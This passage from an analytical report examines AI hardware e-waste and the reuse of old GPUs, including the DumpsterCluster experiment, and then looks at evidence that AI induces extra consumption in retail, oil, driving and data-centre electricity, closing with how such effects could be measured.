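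They estimate that refurbishing processors and returning them to AI servers would avoid 42% of the waste, or 2.1 million tonnes. This is closer to a permanent saving, because each reused processor can take the place of a new one. More efficient chips and models would avoid 16%. The measures overlap, so these percentages can't be added together, and combining the measures could avoid at most 86%.

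### From the rack to the smelter

The company that bought an accelerator can first reuse it by moving it from training to inference or other lighter work. If the company has no such work, or needs the space and power, it can sell the accelerator to a broker or hand it to an IT disposal firm.

Resale value depends heavily on the model. Nvidia's V100 cost about $10,000 when it launched in 2018 and sold second-hand for about $60 in March 2026, according to Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), who collected prices from eBay. The A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory cost $12,000 in 2020 and still sold for $1,900. The V100 had been worth about $215 in May 2024, so it lost most of its remaining value during a shortage of computing. Huang's remark about GPUs gaining value like wine evidently doesn't apply to every old model. Removing, testing and shipping a V100 can cost more than the $60 a buyer will pay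 for it.

*Can tech ever be truly circular?* (Martins, 2026) nevertheless describes a growing market for refurbished hardware in general, as AI increases demand for computing.

Servers also produce waste long before an operator retires them. As *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) describes, drives wear out, fans and power supplies fail, and technicians replace network cards and accelerators during upgrades. Someone then has to decide whether to reuse, repair or melt down each part. *E-Waste-Bench* provides labelled images for training machines to recognise the parts, which is a step towards automating that decision.

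According to *Expert Assessment*, some operators still shred equipment that could be refurbished, because they want to protect data. This security argument is much stronger for storage drives than for accelerators, whose main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. An operator could destroy the drives and sell the rest of the server.

Recyclers shred what nobody reuses, separate the metals and send them to smelters. One European waste company reported that 81% of the mass of the servers it collected was reused or recycled. A server's mass is largely its steel case and other bulky parts, so this percentage is a poor measure of how much scarce metal was recovered. *Expert Assessment* notes that recovering critical raw materials often takes unprofitable manual work. *Garbage Out* reports that recovering the metals in the projected AI waste, including gold, silver and platinum, could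 be worth $14 billion to $28 billion. Some of the equipment also contains lead and chromium, which can get into food and water.

Only 22.3% of the world's 2022 e-waste was documented as collected and recycled. The rest includes equipment that informal workers took apart without protection, often in poorer countries. Fortune (2025) reported that a two-year investigation by the Basel Action Network found at least ten American companies exporting used electronics to Asia and the Middle East. The investigation did not establish how much of this came from AI data centres. Only 11 African countries have e-waste legislation or a national policy, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*.

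### What cloud companies disclose

Microsoft reported that it reused or recycled 90.9% of its servers and components in 2024. Because the figure combines reuse and recycling, it doesn't show how much equipment was resold and how much was shredded for metal, which have very different environmental effects. Amazon also counts the components it recycles together with those it sells. Google publishes the share of its replacement parts that come from refurbished stock, which is a better measure of reuse.

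None of these figures separates accelerators from ordinary servers. Companies were still buying most of their AI hardware in 2024, so the equipment they retired that year was probably mostly ordinary servers. Brokers have had decades to develop a market for those servers, so a high reuse rate for them doesn't mean AI hardware will be reused as often.

### Obstacles to reuse

Newer AI hardware is harder to resell because manufacturers build it in larger units. A graphics card for a standard slot fits millions of computers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 accelerators in a single rack that needs liquid cooling and about 120 kilowatts of power, while many older data centres supply 10 kilowatts or less to a rack. A university could use a few of those accelerators but has nowhere to install the rack. Brokers may learn to divide such systems, as they did with the V100s that Nvidia sold as modules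 for special circuit boards, but the work adds to the cost.

Linda Li of Re-Teck, which recovers and resells hardware, told a conference in 2026 that operators should plan a second use for AI equipment before installing it. Otherwise, valuable equipment may sit idle (Vincent (2026), in *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Re-Teck has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sound because the choice of rack and cooling system determines who can use the equipment later.

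Buyers also have to consider software. The V100 no longer works with the latest version of CUDA, so its owners have to keep old software running or write their own.

Export controls can both increase and reduce the amount of AI hardware discarded. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export accelerators such as the A100 and H100 to China, whether they are new or used. This closes off buyers who might have kept old chips running for years, but countries that can't get the newest chips also have more reason to keep old ones. Wang and colleagues estimate that trade restrictions could increase total waste by up to 14%, because affected countries would need more servers to do the same work.

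### The DumpsterCluster experiment

Cao and colleagues tested the case for reuse by building a cluster entirely from second-hand parts and using it for a year. Their DumpsterCluster has 128 V100s in 16 servers. They paid about $200 for each GPU in 2024 and $32,000 for the whole cluster. By March 2026, when the GPUs cost about $60 each, they could have built it for $22,000.

Each V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). Cao and colleagues therefore divided the model by layer, with as few as one layer on each GPU. Each GPU processes its part and passes a small result to the next, as on an assembly line, so slow connections matter less than they would if several GPUs shared the work of every layer. The servers' ordinary processors handle the transfers while the GPUs keep calculating.

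The method works but is slow. On requests with long prompts and short answers, the 128 V100s processed 1,512 tokens (words or parts of words) a second with the 70-billion-parameter model. Eight H100s processed 19,885, and eight of Nvidia's newer B200s processed 37,045. The old cluster did better with an 8-billion-parameter model, processing about 224,000 tokens a second on the same kind of request, while a single B200 processed 62,651.

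The hardware was reliable. Cao and colleagues stress-tested the GPUs before installing them, rejected the weak ones and allowed for 10% spares. Over the year they recorded 58 incidents and fixed 50 of them with a reset. Five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU failed permanently. They describe this as a device failure rate of 6.25% a year, but the rate for GPUs alone is one in 128, or 0.8%. These figures exclude the GPUs that failed the initial tests.

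Electricity is the main problem. The carbon figures imply that the old cluster used about 1.7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens on long prompts with the larger model, compared with about 0.04 for the B200s. The old cluster's estimate may be too low, since it works out to about 70 watts per GPU, while a V100 can draw 300.

The table gives emissions per million tokens with average American electricity. The V100 figures leave out manufacturing emissions, on the assumption that the chips would otherwise have been thrown away. The B200 figures include manufacturing emissions, spread over five years.

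| Model and type of request | Used V100s | New B200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, long prompts | 4.1 g | 1.15 g | 3.6 |
| 8 billion, sampled conversations | 42.9 g | 1.65 g | 26 |
| 8 billion, long answers | 113 g | 2.8 g | 41 |
| 70 billion, long prompts | 610 g | 15.3 g | 40 |
| 70 billion, long answers | 363 g | 23.0 g | 16 |

Cao and colleagues summarise the old GPUs' disadvantage as about fourfold for the small model and over fortyfold for the large one. The fourfold figure applies only to long prompts. When the answers are long, the old GPUs do as badly with the small model as with the large model on long prompts.

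They conclude that reuse can be sustainable with clean electricity, but their results give this only limited support. With wind power at 10 grams per kilowatt-hour, the V100s still emitted 28 times as much as the B200s on long prompts with the large model. The V100s came closest to the B200s on long prompts with the small model, where they emitted 0.11 grams per million tokens, the same as an H100, compared with 0.07 for a B200.

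Reuse also avoided little new hardware. On long prompts with the large model, the 128 V100s together did about as much work as a third of one B200. With the small model, they did the work of three or four B200s. Delaying the disposal of 16 servers by a few years to avoid buying one modern accelerator is a poor trade-off when the old servers use so much more electricity.

The A100 is a better candidate for reuse than the V100. Used A100s emitted about 2.5 times as much as new B200s on long prompts with the large model, but over three years they were the cheapest option at American electricity prices, at $0.07 per million tokens compared with $0.18 for the B200s and $0.26 for the V100s. Reuse is therefore easier to justify for hardware one or two generations old than for hardware that has lost nearly all its value.

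### Missing records of disposal

De Vries-Gao found that operators don't publish how many AI servers they have, how they are configured or how often they replace them. Recyclers therefore must decide how much capacity to build without knowing how much equipment will arrive. Morand and colleagues report a similar lack of data on what happens to computing equipment at the end of its life, and Wang has called on data-centre operators to disclose how much equipment they retire.

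A table of retirements by age would show when accelerators leave service, but not how much waste they become. To measure the waste, operators would also have to report the mass of the equipment and how much of it was stripped for parts, recycled or sent to landfill. Resold equipment would have to be tracked after the sale, because a chip that a broker buys may go straight to a shredder. Brokers and recyclers already have much of this information, but usually only for the part of the chain they handle.

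## Whether AI increases the use of other resources

AI tools have raised sales in large experiments at online retailers, and households travelled much further when researchers gave them a chauffeur to imitate a self-driving car. These are the best measurements of induction so far, but each covers a single company or a few dozen households, and none shows how much AI has changed the total consumption of goods or fuel. For oil, gas and mining, most of the evidence consists of estimates of how AI could affect costs.

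Even a good experiment measures only behaviour, such as spending or distance travelled, and researchers still have to convert it into materials and energy. For shopping, the conversion is

added burden = extra sales × share that is new consumption × burden per dollar of goods

An experiment at one shop measures the first term well but says little about the second.

### Generative AI in an online shop

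The largest set of experiments took place between September 2023 and June 2024 on a platform that sells goods to consumers in more than 100 countries. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomised trials in which some customers or products got a version of the service with generative AI and the rest got the usual version. Five of the trials measured sales:

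| Use of generative AI | Comparison | Sample | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers questions before a purchase | A message that no help was available | 44,614 customers | +16.3% |
| Interpreting search queries | Basic translation of the query | 1.8 million customers | +2.9% |
| Writing product descriptions | Human descriptions, or none | 4.8 million customers | +2.1% |
| Writing personalised phone notifications | Standard messages by staff | 13.7 million customers | +1.6% (not significant) |
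| Rewriting titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | 1.2 million products | −4.5% (not significant) |

The chatbot did best partly because it was compared with the weakest alternative. In a further test, customers who could use the chatbot and then turn to a human spent 11.5% more than customers served only by humans, a borderline statistically significant difference.

The extra sales came from additional buyers. With the chatbot, about 73 customers in 1,000 bought something, compared with 60 without it, and the average amount each buyer spent did not change significantly. The platform therefore shipped more goods, and returns fell by 3.9% with the AI product descriptions and by 11.4% with the AI notifications.

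Fang and colleagues add up the four positive results and estimate that AI brought in about $5 more per customer per year. This is probably too high for an average customer at the time. About half of it comes from better search, which the platform tested only on people searching in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, languages it had handled poorly. Another $1.31 to $1.64 depends on the assumption that a typical customer asks the chatbot something every two months. However, the platform had more than 60 AI applications by 2025, so the combined effect may have grown since. Two of the five researchers were consultants to the company and a third was its employee.

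The trials recorded purchases only on this platform, mostly for between a day and two months. A customer who bought a lamp because the chatbot answered a question might otherwise have bought it from another shop, or from the same shop a month later. Fang and colleagues note that competition could offset the gains once every retailer uses AI.

If a customer spends $5 more a year on the platform and $4 less at other shops, only $1 is new shopping. At an illustrative 0.5 kg of CO2e per dollar of goods, the added emissions are 0.5 kg a year, not the 2.5 kg implied by counting all $5. The effect on total emissions also depends on what the customer would otherwise have done with that dollar. Buying goods instead of petrol may reduce emissions, while buying goods instead of saving the money increases them, at least for now.

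### Switching personalisation off

Another way to estimate what AI adds is to remove it. On one day in summer 2019, a Chinese shopping platform stopped using personal data to choose which products a random group of customers saw on its homepage. It showed them generally popular products instead. The trial included 555,800 customers in all. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, one of two papers on the trial, identifies the platform as Alibaba. The AI was an ordinary recommendation algorithm, not a generative model.

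Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, found that sales through homepage recommendations fell by 81% without personalisation. The same customers used the search bar more, and their extra purchases through search offset 52.8% of the loss. Measuring only homepage sales would therefore have made the effect of personalisation look about twice as large as it was.

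The overall effect was smaller still as a share of what people bought. Purchases through search rose by 6.4%, which implies that people normally bought nearly seven times as much through search as through the homepage. Purchases through the two channels together therefore fell by only about 5%. Some customers may have made up for this the next day or in another shop, so their total consumption probably fell by less. A one-day trial also cannot show whether people would gradually lose interest in an app with dull recommendations.

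One detail does suggest that recommendations can create new wants. Without personal data, the algorithm showed people about four times as many groceries and furnishings, and they then searched for 20% more of these products. It showed them 90% fewer products in categories such as clothing, and they searched for 9% more, presumably because they already wanted clothes and had to look for them. The extra searches for groceries and furnishings resemble induction, while those for clothing resemble purchases that would have happened anyway. However, Yuan and colleagues measured these category effects by the products people looked at, not by what they bought.

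*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* also reports a randomised experiment at a large online retailer, in which personalised rankings led to more purchases than a list of bestsellers. Like the Alibaba trial, it compares personalisation with a simpler way of choosing which products to display, so it does not show what people would buy without recommendations.

### Advertising across many shops

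In *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Online Consumer Behavior*, Vilma Todri used a panel of consumers to study people who install ad-blockers. Unlike data from a single retailer, a panel includes what customers buy elsewhere. Ad-blockers reduced online spending by about $14.2 billion a year, or 1.45% according to a summary by the ARF, an advertising research organisation. People also moved some of their spending from unfamiliar brands to ones they had bought before.

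This figure is more relevant to total consumption than the retail trials, because it includes purchases that moved from one online seller to another. It suggests that much of the effect of advertising is to redirect spending, but that some of it is additional. The panel was not a randomised experiment, so other differences between people who do and don't block advertisements could explain part of the result. People who block advertisements may also have spent some of the missing money in physical shops. The figure also covers all advertising, whereas AI's contribution is only the difference in effect between advertisements chosen or written with AI and those companies would otherwise have run.

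### Oil, gas and mining

In extraction, AI software interprets underground surveys, simulates reservoirs or predicts when equipment will fail, and the other resource is any additional fuel or metal that people consume as a result. Oil and gas companies have invested heavily in computing for decades. The International Energy Agency's summary *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* reports that they owned 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024, and that their computing capacity grew by almost 70% a year. This shows that the companies find computing worth paying for, but not how much additional oil it has produced.

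The IEA's 2017 report on digital technology estimated that its widespread use could cut oil and gas production costs by 10 to 20% and increase technically recoverable resources by about 5%. Output might not rise with recoverable resources, because companies leave oil in the ground if it costs too much to extract or if they expect too little demand.

Company statements are more specific but no easier to check. In 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud and data-analysis technology could help increase production in the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico by up to 50,000 oil-equivalent barrels a day by 2025. That is about 0.05% of world oil consumption. The figure was a forecast in a press release about a commercial partnership, and it did not separate AI's contribution from that of the other technology.

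Even if the forecast came true, the world would not burn 50,000 more barrels a day. Additional oil lowers the price slightly, which leads consumers to use more and other producers to pump less. Let *d* be the percentage by which consumption rises when the price falls by 1%, and *s* the percentage by which producers cut output. Then

extra consumption = extra supply × d ÷ (d + s)

With illustrative values of 0.3 for *d* and 0.6 for *s*, consumption rises by a third of the extra supply, or about 17,000 barrels a day, and other producers cut their output by 33,000. That share is larger if consumers respond strongly to prices, and smaller if exporters such as Saudi Arabia cut production to support the price.

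A small percentage increase in oil use could still add more emissions than AI's electricity use does. With the same values, if AI cut every oil producer's costs by 10%, the price would fall by 6.7% and consumption would rise by 2%. The IEA's *AI and climate change* puts emissions from burning fuel at about 35,000 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and oil accounts for roughly a third. A 2% increase would add about 230 million tonnes a year, compared with 180 million tonnes from the electricity that all data centres use. There is no evidence that AI has lowered costs this much across the industry, but the possible size of the effect is a reason to collect better data.

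According to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, the IEA has warned that cheaper extraction with AI could increase demand for oil and gas. The IEA has not published an estimate of this increase alongside its estimates of savings. AI also helps companies find and repair methane leaks, which reduces the emissions from each barrel but not the number of barrels produced.

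There is less evidence on mining. Kunkel and colleagues cite predictions that AI will lower the cost of exploring for deep-sea minerals and increase the rate of discovery, but they give no figures for output. The formula for oil also applies to metals, but here the other producers include recyclers. Cheaper ore can displace recycled metal, so mining can grow by more than metal consumption does.

### Households with a chauffeur

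Few people own a car that can drive itself everywhere, so researchers at the University of California have imitated one with chauffeurs, who can take people to work, collect the shopping alone or drive the car home without passengers to avoid parking fees. The larger of two studies, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, 2022), gave 43 households in the Sacramento region a chauffeur for one or two weeks.

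The number of trips rose by 25%, and the chauffeur was alone in the car for 85% of the additional trips. The distance driven rose by 60%. More than half of that increase came from trips without passengers, as the US Department of Transportation's *A Study Utilizing a Chauffeur Service to Mimic Fully Automated Vehicle Travel* (2023) also notes, so the distance driven with passengers rose by less than 30%. Some of the increase with passengers replaced other kinds of travel. *Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports that use of public transport fell more than any other kind of travel, and that people also walked and cycled less.

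In an earlier pilot, Harb, Xiao and colleagues tracked only 13 people, all from the San Francisco Bay Area, for a week before they had a chauffeur, a week with one and a week afterwards (*Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Cars*). Their combined driving distance rose by 83% with the chauffeur (Brasuell, 2019, *Study Finds a Way to Duplicate the Effect of Self-Driving Cars*). The increase was largest in the evening and on longer trips.

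These results probably overstate what would happen over a year. The households did not pay for the chauffeur and knew the service would soon end, so they had a reason to fit in visits and errands while it lasted. A chauffeur can also carry bags into the house, which a self-driving car cannot do. On the other hand, a week is too short for anyone to respond to easier commuting by moving further from work. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since both samples are small and come from northern California.

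If the car stays the same, driving 60% farther uses about 60% more fuel. An electric car that used less than 62% of the energy per kilometre would cancel the increase, but an electric car with a human driver would save that energy too. The effect of AI is therefore the difference in energy use between a self-driving electric car and one with a human driver.

Unlike privately owned cars, robotaxis charge passengers for each trip, which discourages frivolous ones. But they also drive empty between customers and to charging depots. Human-driven ride-hailing gives an idea of how much. In 2018, ride-hailing cars in California drove about 39% of their distance without a passenger, according to the state's Air Resources Board. At that rate, a car drives 1.64 km for every kilometre with a passenger, so someone who switches from their own car to such a service causes 64% more driving for the same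 trips. Switching from a human-driven taxi with the same share of empty driving would not increase driving unless they made more trips.

Robotaxi companies could reduce the share of distance their cars drive empty by matching them with customers more efficiently or by having them wait near busy areas. Useful data would include that share and the kind of transport each passenger would otherwise have used.

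### Google's prompts and Google's electricity

AI computing has the clearest record of rising efficiency, so it is an obvious place to look for rebound. Google cut the energy used by a median Gemini text prompt 33-fold in a year, from roughly 8 watt-hours to the 0.24 watt-hours that Rottenberg and colleagues report. The company's electricity use kept rising over the same period. According to Google's environmental report for 2024, its data centres used 30.8 terawatt-hours that year, 27% more than in 2023 and more than twice as much as in 2020.

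This does not show that efficiency caused the growth. Google does not publish how many prompts Gemini receives, so nobody outside the company can calculate the total energy those prompts use. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025. If Gemini had received as many at 0.24 watt-hours each, they would have used about 0.2 terawatt-hours a year, or less than 1% of the electricity in Google's data centres. The rest would have gone to training and Google's other services.

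The median also doesn't reflect how much the most demanding prompts use. Some text prompts, such as requests for long reports, may use many times more than the median, so the average could have fallen by much less than 33-fold. The figure also excludes image and video generation.

Measuring rebound would require knowing how many prompts people sent *because* of the efficiency gain:

rebound = energy used by the extra prompts ÷ energy the improvement would have saved without them

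Suppose a gain in efficiency cuts the use per prompt from 33 units to 1, and the number of prompts triples as a result. Each original prompt should save 32 units, but the two additional prompts use 2 of them, so the rebound is about 6%. The number of prompts would have to increase 33-fold for rebound to cancel the whole saving.

Many Gemini users pay nothing per prompt, so they do not notice when it becomes cheaper for Google to answer. Google can respond to the lower cost by giving more people access, adding AI answers to products where users did not ask for them, or running larger models that use more energy per answer. To estimate this kind of rebound, a researcher would need to know which services Google would have launched at the old cost.

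Across the whole industry, efficiency and demand have also grown together. Between 2015 and 2022, the work done by data centres grew by 340%, while their electricity use, excluding cryptocurrency, grew by only 20 to 70%, so energy per unit of work fell by roughly 60 to 70%. In 2025, the electricity use of data centres rose by 17% and that of AI infrastructure by 50%, according to Gruppo TIM's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a summary of an IEA report. Demand is evidently growing faster than efficiency, but this again does not prove rebound.

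### What AI could save

The IEA has also estimated how much AI could reduce emissions in industry, transport and buildings. In its Widespread Adoption Case, the reduction is 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, equal to about 4% of the world's emissions from burning fuel in 2024. This reduction is four times what the IEA expects all data centres to emit in 2035 in its main projection, and three times what it expects if AI grows much faster.

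The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it includes only existing applications and leaves out any discoveries that AI might make. The IEA scaled up results from case studies to whole sectors. For example, better control of heating and air conditioning can save around 10% of a building's energy, and better routes and driving can save 5 to 10% in transport. The case also accounts for regions that lack the necessary digital infrastructure.

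The estimate is generous in assuming that companies and governments overcome many of the obstacles to adoption. The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure this. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, which covers the IEA's later work, reports that the energy industry's use of AI remains slow and fragmented. In an IEA survey, energy companies blamed a lack of digital skills, fragmented data, security concerns and weak policy support.

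The IEA's figures imply that AI would have to achieve between a quarter and a third of the projected savings to offset the emissions of all data centres in 2035. AI may achieve that even if adoption is disappointing. But the IEA does not subtract induction from the projected savings, although it warns that self-driving cars could draw people away from public transport and that such rebound effects could negate the savings.

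The chauffeur study suggests this could easily happen. Suppose AI cuts every car's fuel use by 10% through better routes and smoother driving. If 19% of equally car-dependent households then got a self-driving car and drove 60% further, total fuel use would return to its original level.

Savings can also help a company grow. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that proven AI applications could reduce the energy costs of energy-intensive firms by 3 to 10 percentage points. A steelmaker with lower costs can reduce its prices and sell more steel. Some of that extra steel would replace the output of less efficient competitors, which saves energy, and some would be new consumption.

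The telecommunications industry has made bolder claims. In two reports discussed by Rottenberg and colleagues, the industry groups GSMA and GeSI claim that digital technology can save up to ten times the emissions it causes. Critics object that these reports extrapolate from small studies to the whole economy. The IEA's estimate uses the same basic method, but it is more useful because the IEA states that the result depends on adoption that is not yet under way.

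### A simulation that included both sides

Few studies have tried to add the savings and the induced consumption together. The main attempt, a simulation that Hilty, Arnfalk and colleagues described in 2006, predates generative AI. The simulation, sponsored by a research institute of the European Commission, covered the period from 2000 to 2020 in the 15 countries that were in the European Union in 2000. The researchers ran their model once with information and communication technology (ICT) developing as experts expected, and again with ICT frozen at its 2000 level. The difference between the two runs was the estimated effect of ICT.

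The overall effect on most environmental indicators was weak, because large effects in opposite directions tended to cancel out. Software that controlled heating saved energy, and so did replacing some physical goods with digital services. In freight, better logistics made transport faster and cheaper, so companies moved more goods over longer distances. The model linked demand to both the price and the speed of transport, so it captured this increase, which a study of fuel use per lorry would miss.

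In 2015 Mohammad Ahmadi Achachlouei and Lorenz Hilty checked the simulation against what happened between 2000 and 2012. None of the three scenarios that experts had written for the economy and other outside conditions was realistic. Rerunning the model with real data for those years gave much the same main results, although the environmental benefits of ICT were slightly larger.

This makes it less likely that the result came from bad forecasts. The second run kept the model's assumptions about cause and effect, such as how strongly demand for freight responds to cost, so it does not confirm them. The results do not apply directly to AI, which may have a different mix of uses from the ICT of 2000, but the method would transfer well.

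### How to measure net induction

A convincing study of induction in retail would give an AI shopping tool to some participants, chosen at random, and record everything all participants buy, in every shop, for at least a year. This would distinguish new consumption from purchases that moved between shops or months. The study would also need to record the type and weight of the goods, since $20 spent on a music subscription has a very different environmental burden from $20 spent on shoes.

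A trial under way in the United States, described in *Advertising and the Cost of Search* (Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo, 2026), has several of these features. The researchers plan to include 1,200 people. Each will spend three months with no display advertisements, with advertisements that ignore their personal data, or with the usual targeted ones. The researchers collect purchase histories from before and during the trial, and check whether people had already searched for a product before an advertisement led them to it. The trial is due to end in May 2027 and has no results yet.

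Measuring total spending is not the trial's main purpose, and the trial may be too small to detect changes in it. With 400 people in each group, it can reliably detect a difference of 0.20 standard deviations in an outcome measured once per person. People's spending varies widely, and if the standard deviation is as large as the average, that means a difference of 20%. Detecting an effect of 1.45%, the size Todri found for ad-blockers, would take about 76,000 people in each group. Comparing each person's spending with their earlier purchases would reduce that number, but probably not to 400. A bank or payment company could run a large enough trial with its customers' consent.

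Randomising individuals still misses effects that work through markets. If an AI tool helps every shop sell more clothes, manufacturers may expand and prices may fall, even for people who never use the tool. Researchers could capture more of these effects by introducing the tool in some cities a year before others and measuring total sales and deliveries in each city. Transport researchers could likewise compare total traffic and public transport use in cities that admit robotaxis at different times.

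Oil needs another approach because it has a single world market, so no region is unaffected and can serve as a comparison. Companies could publish the costs and output of similar fields that adopted AI at different dates, which would show how much supply AI adds. Economists would then have to estimate how much of that supply becomes new consumption, using responses to past price changes. The result would be less certain than that of an experiment, but it would be based on production records rather than forecasts in press releases.
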